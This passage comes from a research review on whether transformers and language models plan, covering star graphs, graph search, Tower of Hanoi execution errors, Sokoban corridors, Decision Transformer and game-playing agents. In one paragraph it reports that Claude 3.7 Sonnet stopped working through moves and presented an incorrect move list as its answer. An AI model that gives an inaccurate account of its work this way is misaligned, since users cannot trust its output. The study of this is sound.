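The proposed alternative, *teacherless* training, replaces the correct answer so far with dummy tokens, so the model cannot copy from it and must predict every node from the prompt alone. The model learned to predict the later nodes first, as it would if it was working backwards from the goal. But GPT-2 Large could not learn the task this way at all on two of the graphs, and the small transformer learned it only on the easiest graph. *Reversed* training still shows the model the correct answer so far but asks for the path from goal to start, which removes the need for look-ahead.

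In the "first node only" column, the model had no later nodes to predict and so could not use the copying rule, yet it still did no better than chance. Removing the shortcut was therefore not enough for the model to learn the first node. The shortcut does harm by letting the model predict the later nodes without learning from them how to find the path.

### Other ways of training

Several groups have since used the star graph to test other training methods. One is *multi-token prediction*, in which a model learns to predict several future tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses how this helps a two-layer transformer on a tiny star graph, where the solution again starts from the end node. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), however, multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five arms of length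 five, and only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy.

*Diffusion* language models start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, so they do not have to write from left to right. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), ordinary left-to-right models stayed at about 20% accuracy on a five-arm graph, while standard diffusion models reached near-perfect accuracy. But the diffusion models' training was unstable, and some runs never found the backward solution.

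These results support Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis of the star-graph failure. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several alternative training objectives of this kind made models noticeably worse at predicting the next word of short stories.

It is much less clear how far the diagnosis extends beyond star graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to write a resolution from the backstory already on the page, but would never learn to plan the backstory in advance. They did not test very large models.

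Bachmann and Nagarajan also doubted that reinforcement learning would help, since a model that gives the right plan almost no probability will rarely produce it and earn a reward. This concern applies less to reasoning models, which can write the path backwards first and then copy it out in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan themselves name training on intermediate steps as an immediate way around the problem.

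### Matching pieces of a computation

Even without a harmful shortcut, a model may learn parts of a method rather than the whole. Dziri, Lu and colleagues studied this in *Faith and Fate* (2023), using multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two that are next to each other in the list. They drew each solution as a *computation graph*, in which every intermediate result is a node with arrows from the results it depends on. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain.

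GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. To rule out too little training as the cause of the errors, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on step-by-step solutions gave the same result. So did training far past the point where accuracy levelled off, which cost $50,000 for one version of the data.

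The team then searched the training examples for the partial computation leading up to each node. At the same depth, these computations appeared in the training data much more often for test problems that the model got right than for those it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models solve such problems by matching stored pieces, which is close to the recall view. The evidence is a correlation, though, and pieces that occur often may also be easier for other reasons.

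Other results point the same way. On multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size not seen in training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the written working. Models also picked up partial rules that need no real multiplication. The team predicted these with a measure of how far some inputs X reduce the uncertainty H about one part Y of the answer:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

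The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so the measure is 1 for those inputs. As predicted, models often got that digit right even when the rest of the product was wrong.

Dziri and colleagues note that a transformer can in theory solve all three tasks, so fixed depth does not explain these failures. Their findings come from experiments on language models from 2023, none of them a reasoning model. The suggestion that transformers have a fundamental weakness extrapolates from those experiments, and it fits poorly with the results of the newer models that Corrêa and colleagues tested.

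### Learning to search a graph

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on an unlimited supply of computer-generated graphs. They could therefore inspect the networks' internals and control all the training data, which Dziri and colleagues could not do with GPT-3. Each example gave a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and the network had to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal.

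Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. In randomly drawn graphs, the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. The team then generated a balanced set, in which all look-aheads up to 20 were equally common and simple rules of thumb did not work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, each with at most 41 points, searched almost perfectly. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but none longer.

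To find out how the network did it, the researchers altered individual attention weights and input tokens and checked which changes affected the answer. They found that the network keeps a record, for each point, of other points reachable from it. If point 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, a layer merges the two records, so that 5 counts as reachable from 1. This happens for all points at once, and a record can double in length at every layer. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers use the same method to solve large graphs with few layers, but this network learned it during training.

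With eight layers and 14 training runs for each graph size, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, bigger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner but were not consistently better at finding the full one.

Having networks write out their steps helped only in part. The team trained networks to continue a depth-first search, which follows one route to a dead end and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough to learn this for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew, and extra parameters gave no benefit after accounting for the extra computation they required.

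Extrapolating from very small networks, Saparov and colleagues inferred that standard training would not teach future transformers to search. They allowed that much larger models, or training that moves from easy to hard problems, might do better. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give a reason to think the training data matters more than size. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two points are connected when no shortest route in the graph is longer than 3ᴸ steps. The model learns this general method from training graphs within that limit, but graphs with longer shortest routes lead it to learn a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. When the team removed those graphs from the training data, ordinary transformers learned the exact method too.

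Whether transformers learn connectivity also depends on the shape of the graph. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers became nearly perfect on grids but failed to generalise on graphs made of separate chains.

### How far larger models look ahead without writing

Bachmann and Nagarajan found no look-ahead on star graphs, whereas Saparov and colleagues trained networks to look many steps ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) explains the difference by separating the ability to carry out a look-ahead procedure from the ability to discover it. Saparov's networks were trained on short and long problems together, so they could learn to look two steps ahead and then extend the method. Xu and colleagues removed that help by training each model on star graphs of a single length. They asked only for the first node, so the models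 could not copy from earlier parts of the answer.

| Model | Most steps at which it beat chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |

The test was lenient, since a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan may have seen complete failure because the arms in their experiments were at least four steps long, just beyond what the small transformer could learn. Larger models did far better with many arms but only slightly better with long ones.

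Models trained directly on six-step problems never rose above chance. But some models trained on shorter problems could solve ones of up to eight steps, so discovering the method was harder than applying it. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write the backward path before answering solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

GPT-5.4 normally reasons in writing before it answers, but the researchers turned that reasoning off. They also could not fine-tune the model, so the seven-step figure, which dates from March 2026, is a lower limit on what it could learn. The score suggests that extensive training, including reinforcement learning, had not given the model deep look-ahead within a single pass. In normal use, it can write the steps down instead of fitting the whole search into one pass.

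## The view that models plan but slip while carrying out long plans

A model that writes out its steps can look much further ahead than its layers alone allow, but a mistake in any step can ruin a long plan. Many reported planning failures may therefore have causes other than poor planning. The model may know what to do but slip while doing it, or run out of room for its answer. Sometimes the test is faulty. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from execution (carrying out the plan's steps) and argues that researchers have often mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning.

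### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that its errors are independent of one another, and that it never corrects them. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. To find the length H at which its success rate falls to *s*, set *p*ᴴ = *s* and take logarithms:

H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is close to −(1 − *p*), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes H about ten times as long. A small improvement in single-step accuracy can therefore make a large difference on a long task.

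The Tower of Hanoi shows how demanding this is. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 onto it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Seven disks take 127 moves and ten take 1,023.

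| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Chance of solving 7 disks | Chance of solving 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 28% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 88% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |

To have an even chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, a model must average no more than about one error in 1,500 moves. A model that understands the puzzle perfectly could still fail nearly every time if it makes errors much more often than that.

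The formula's assumptions rarely hold exactly. A reasoning model may go back and correct a mistake, which makes the formula too pessimistic. Some steps are harder than others, and an early error can make later ones more likely. In long games, a model may also fail to recall facts it needs. The formula is mainly useful as a baseline for comparing real results.

### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

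Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning because it gives the model the plan and all the knowledge needed to carry it out. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan is a series of these words, and the model receives one or more of them in each turn. It looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word stands for −15, the answer is 25.

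The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and not allowing them to write intermediate text. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones could already do every step.

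Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which is inconsistent with a constant *p*. Sinha and colleagues investigated this by replacing the models' earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the text explained some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. A model trained to produce likely continuations of text continues a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

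Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation history, and they did not refer back to previous answers. Deleting the history helped the other models too, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

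A final experiment put all the words into a single turn and searched for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without intermediate text, even the largest models managed no more than about six words. The reasoning models did far better:

| Model (2025) | Longest list | Step accuracy the formula implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
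| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The implied accuracies are so close that a test of single steps would barely distinguish these models. But addition is an easier test of long execution than a game is, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, while each move in a game depends on the position after the previous move.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

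The best-known argument about execution began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They studied four puzzles because they wanted tasks they could make harder without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
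| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks | Grows roughly in proportion to *n* |

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less intermediate text, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

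When Shojaee and colleagues gave models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, since following a method should take much less work than finding one, and took this as evidence that models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps.

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that it was a joke. One of its objections was still plainly right. The Apple team had tested models on River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and that puzzle has no solution.

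Lawsen's argument about output length was weaker. An early version assumed that a model must repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Models do not do this, and at about ten tokens per move they would reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen then argued that models stop early by choice, citing an answer that broke off "to avoid making this too long". When he asked instead for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. This shows that they know the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could devise one, because solutions to this puzzle are common in textbooks and online.

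In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Lawrence Chan describes rerunning part of the experiment and reading the models' answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave an incorrect list of moves without working them out. This explains why the intermediate text became shorter. Chan saw not working through the moves as good judgement, since a person would also write a program instead of listing a thousand moves.

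Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes only 255 moves, far too few to exceed any output limit. He accepted that models can solve the puzzle with code, but saw that as support for combining neural networks with symbolic programs.

The Apple team revised its paper in response. It dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, and noted that most models had already failed with three pairs. It also tested whether the slips came from choosing tokens randomly, by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. R1 then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it chose tokens randomly. Randomness was therefore not the cause, but the slips could still be errors of execution, because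 the most probable token can also be wrong.

A constant, independent error rate also does not fully explain the team's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. With eight disks, its first error typically came around move 40. If the chance of an error were the same on every move, a model that typically failed around move 40 would get through 31 moves only about half the time. Claude also got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The size of the task thus affected the early moves, perhaps because the model switched to a less careful method when the task required a long answer, as Chan observed.

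Failures on River Crossing are harder to attribute to execution, since Claude usually went wrong after about four moves. The Apple team suspected that the web contains few examples of the larger puzzles. Chan replied that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, and that this puzzle requires a search, while Tower of Hanoi only requires following a fixed procedure. But he also noticed that models did much better when the puzzle had one of its more familiar names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands". Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their reasoning had not reached it, which suggests they recalled it.

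### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position just reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving back and forth without end. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that its models' answers never reached the token limit, so output length was not the main problem there either.

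On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out a long plan reliably but struggled to find a short one, which is the opposite of what the execution view predicts. When the test included only puzzles with a solution, the model could solve 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because it has a simple routine: two pairs cross, then one of them brings the boat back and fetches the next pair. This routine doesn't work with a boat for three.

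Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer a more precise version of that view in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised answer would not work. The prompt gave an exact rule for choosing the disk, based on the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form, counted from the right. Move 4 is 100 in binary, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. Even with this rule, accuracy collapsed on long sequences.

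Their explanation is that attention always gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. These small errors build up over the text and produce a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two parameters: *r*, the amount of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of wrong directions in which the output can drift. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

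Accuracy then stays high for a while and falls more suddenly than *p*ⁿ. If a model succeeds half the time at 100 moves, this formula gives 94% at 50 moves and 16% at 200, whereas constant, independent errors would give 71% and 25%. The formula fitted almost all of the eight tasks tested, but it did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until the prompt forced the model to use a particular method. These models were given the method, so their failures cannot come from being unable to find it, but a good fit does not prove that attention noise is the cause.

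Errors can also cluster on particular steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models a winning strategy and asked for one move per call, showing only the current position. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. Voting works well when the error rate on every move is this low. If three independent attempts at a move are each wrong 8% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues had already used this kind of voting to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi without an error.

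Voting failed on the larger Checker Jumping puzzles. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but they got a few moves wrong more than half the time, so adding votes didn't help. When they erred, they had usually chosen a correct move but miscopied the board, adding or losing a checker in a long row of the same colour. A model can therefore get nearly every step right and still fail to solve the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé overcame these errors by having the model predict eight steps ahead from several recent positions and then vote on the results. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% to 76%. With 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves, GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 80%.

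Some newer models go further without such help. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty, and all the models failed at the highest level of a water-jug puzzle. On formal planning tasks, the newer models that Corrêa and colleagues tested wrote valid plans of several hundred steps, so the problem sizes at which models collapsed in 2025 were not a fixed limit.

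### One box in a corridor

In January 2026, several reasoning models still failed to solve a much simpler puzzle. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced the game to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal.

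DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B each attempted every corridor eight times. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations. Accuracy declined consistently once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models almost always failed on long corridors. An answer of 30 moves is far too short to reach an output limit, but on longer corridors the models often repeated themselves in their intermediate text until they reached the cap of 32,768 tokens.

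Monti and colleagues suggest that this points to a fundamental limit on forward planning, but their analysis supports a narrower conclusion, because a corridor offers no alternatives to compare and they attribute most of the errors to miscounting its squares. If the chance of miscounting is *p* for each square, the chance of counting ℓ squares correctly is (1 − *p*)^ℓ, which is the step-accuracy formula. This formula does not explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at around 50 squares, which the researchers tentatively attribute to memorisation.

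They then gave GPT-5-mini access to classical planners. The model received a correct PDDL description of the rules and only had to describe the particular corridor, and the planner found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly, even though this setup should have removed any weakness in planning or in writing out a long answer. The model's PDDL contained a syntax error in seven of 320 runs. More often, the model described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved a different puzzle from the one given. Vertical corridors, which were spread over many lines in the prompt, caused more trouble than horizontal ones.

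This is a problem for the view that a planning tool will help a model that only slips in execution, because the model made its mistake before there was a plan to execute. It is also weak evidence about planning, because how far a model gets depends heavily on the kind of step it has to repeat, and these models count identical squares badly. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested long chains of simple deductions instead, and found that the same GPT-5-mini made errors only about 1% of the time even at a problem size of 144.

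## The view that the limit is unfamiliar ground, not planning

GPT-5-mini failed on long Sokoban corridors but made few errors in long chains of simple deductions, perhaps because its training prepared it better for the deductions. On this view, models plan acceptably in situations like those in their training data and fail in situations unlike them, which researchers call *out of distribution*. A failure in an unfamiliar game would then show a gap in training rather than an inability to plan. The recall view, by contrast, denies that models plan even in familiar situations.

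### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The theory behind this view comes largely from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, as distinct from its skill at a task. The reason, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, is that developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone doesn't show how well the system generalises.

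Suppose that two programs play a game equally well, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. They have the same skill, but one of them acquired it far more efficiently. For a given level of skill at a task, and leaving out weights and averages, Chollet's measure has the form

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations differ from those it learned from.

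A high score on Blocksworld may therefore reflect skill acquired through training, while a low score in an unfamiliar game may reflect slow learning of the rules instead of poor planning. ARC-AGI-3 uses newly invented games for this reason. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition built so closely around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

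### Learning to play from recordings

A transformer that learns a game entirely from recordings of play offers a simple case of bought skill. Plain imitation of such recordings copies good and bad players alike. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, found a way to ask for good play. They labelled every step of a recording with its *return-to-go*, the total reward still to come in that recording:

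R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

A recording then becomes a sequence of returns, states and actions,

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …,

and the network learns to predict each action from the steps before it, much as a language model predicts words. To play, the user sets the first return to the desired score. The network produces the kind of action that preceded such a score in the recordings, and after each step the software subtracts the reward just earned from the target. The system never examines alternative futures. It is a policy with a dial for how well it should play.

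Chen and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on four Atari games, using 500,000 of the 50 million steps that another program had recorded while learning. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional gamer. CQL estimates the value of each action instead of copying the recorded actions.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Plain imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
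| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

In simulated robot tasks with plenty of data, imitating only the highest-scoring recordings often worked about as well as asking the model for a high return. That request therefore seems to work largely by picking out the good recordings, which is a problem when no single recording is good enough.

Suppose that the training data contain these three runs:

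| Recording | Route | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → M → X | 0 |
| 2 | B → M → G | 10 |
| 3 | A → Y | 1 |

For a player starting at A, the best route is A → M → G. Every move on it appears in the recordings, but no run that started at A earned more than 1 point. If the user asks for 1 point, the model goes to Y. If the user asks for 10, the data do not determine what the model will do, because that target never occurred with A in training.

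A method that estimates values has no such trouble. It uses the rule

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′),

which says that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. The best recorded move from M earns 10, so moving from A to M is also worth 10, and the method prefers it to Y. M connects the two recordings.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this joining *trajectory stitching*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls difficulty with stitching "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers and covers later variants that try to overcome it. Chen and colleagues reported one result that looks like stitching, in which their model found shortest paths through a graph after training only on random walks. But if random walks cover a graph well, many of the short routes will already appear whole in the data.

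Randomness causes a different problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates it with a one-move game. The player chooses between a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half of the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The other never pays exactly 1, so it can be ignored here. The player in the recorded games chose each of the three actions equally often.

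Now the user asks for a return of 1. The model imitates the recordings that earned 1, and these include the gambles that happened to win:

P(gamble | return of 1) = (⅓ · ½) / (⅓ · ½ + ⅓ · 1) = ⅓.

It therefore gambles a third of the time and earns about −0.17 on average (⅓ · (−2.5) + ⅔ · 1), when it could have earned 1 every time. More recordings would not help, because selecting those that earned 1 always removes the losing gambles.

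Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups the recordings so that the grouping does not depend on luck, then replaces each recording's return with its group's average. This raised the result from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, where the best possible score was 1, and from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that asking for a return yields the best policy only under strict conditions, including a nearly deterministic environment.

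These problems complicate the view that models fail only on unfamiliar ground. The gambling model fails however often it has seen the game, because it learned to predict the moves winners made rather than which moves make winning more likely. In the stitching example, every place and every move is familiar and only their combination is new. The view includes no definition of unfamiliar ground, so it is unclear whether this example counts.

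### Game-playing models on games they have not seen

A model trained on many games might learn something that carries over to new ones. DeepMind tried this with Gato, a single network trained on hundreds of tasks, including Atari games, robot control, image captioning and conversation. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports Gato's results on four tasks left out of its training data.

Ideally, Gato would have learned each new task from demonstrations in its prompt. The demonstrations were too long for its context limit, so the team fine-tuned a smaller version of the network on them. The results therefore show how much earlier training helps a model learn a new task, not whether it can do the task without further training.

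On two tasks with no images, balancing a pole and assembling parts with a robot arm, training on everything gave the best results. On a task of foraging for apples in a 3D world, earlier training on similar worlds was enough to approach the maximum score. On the Atari game Boxing, earlier training didn't help, and a network trained from scratch seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones.

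Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used far more games in *NitroGen*. They collected 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, choosing videos that show the player's controller on screen so that software could read the button presses. NitroGen takes one frame as input and outputs the next 16 controller actions. To test it on unseen games, the team left one game out of training, fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of play from that game, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same play.

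Pretraining improved NitroGen's success rate by an average of 10% in a roguelike seen from above at an angle and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 25% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 50%. With 30 hours of play from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. Action role-playing games made up about a third of the training video, and combat is similar in many of them. The gains were therefore largest where the new game most resembled the old ones, as the familiarity view predicts. They are weak evidence about planning, because Magne and colleagues state that NitroGen only reacts to what it sees and cannot plan over long horizons.

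SIMA 2 comes closer to a test of planning because it is built on Gemini and can reason in words while it plays. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained a small Gemini model to follow instructions in ten 3D environments, seven of them commercial games. The model sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite, the version underlying SIMA 2, succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in those environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded on 7.0%. SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players.

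The team then tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on: Minecraft, and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, while the earlier SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. People who had never played either game succeeded at their first attempt on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team warns against comparing these figures too closely with SIMA 2's, because people often ran out of time while the model often explored badly. People also stopped being beginners within two or three tasks, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet wants to measure.

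SIMA 2 also improved at ASKA by training on its own play. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. The team then trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose over several rounds until every task was above 50, the threshold for success, and some scores exceeded those of human recordings. But Gemini assigned the scores, and the tasks included some that take little planning, such as picking up sticks and going to sleep in a shelter.

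The same reservation applies to most of the evidence from unseen games. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of a third new game, The Gunk, but a person told it what to do at each stage. These models can use a familiar skill, such as walking to an object or finding the right button, in a world that looks different, but the tests seldom required them to work out a long sequence of actions there.

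### Predicting moves without learning the map

A model can also seem familiar with an environment it has learned little about. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The true street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links.

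The team made three training sets: shortest routes, routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. All three models did well by the usual standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and on new pairs of start and destination they produced a valid route at least 96% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

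However, legal moves are weak evidence that a model has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a variant of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping disks until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the disks on the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are almost never full.

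Their own tests draw on a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. If L(q) is the set of all move sequences that are legal from state q, then

q₁ = q₂ exactly when L(q₁) = L(q₂).

A model that has learned the map should therefore allow the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same place, and different ones after routes that lead to different places. The team also tested *detours*, sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and leaving it to find its way from there.

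| Trained on | Recognises the same state (1 is perfect) | Tells states apart (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The percentages at the top of the table are the chance of a detour at each turn. Sequences in the shortest-route data average about 41 tokens, so at a rate of 1% about a third of routes would contain a detour. About a third of all routes failed at that rate, so a single detour was apparently enough to make a route fail in most cases.

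The map the team reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors in the routes do not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

These results fit the familiarity view. A model trained only on efficient routes has never seen a recovery from a wrong turn, while random walks consist mostly of wrong turns and recoveries. The pattern was the same in Othello, where a model trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificially generated games continued to play almost perfectly. But the random-walk taxi model shows that a model can handle detours well even with a very poor map, as long as its training covers enough of the city.

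Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model could use what it had learned to answer a new kind of question. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted positions in solar systems it had not seen almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation,

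F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

so the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of this force and then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. On five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which ignores both the distance and the other mass. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered Newton's law every time.

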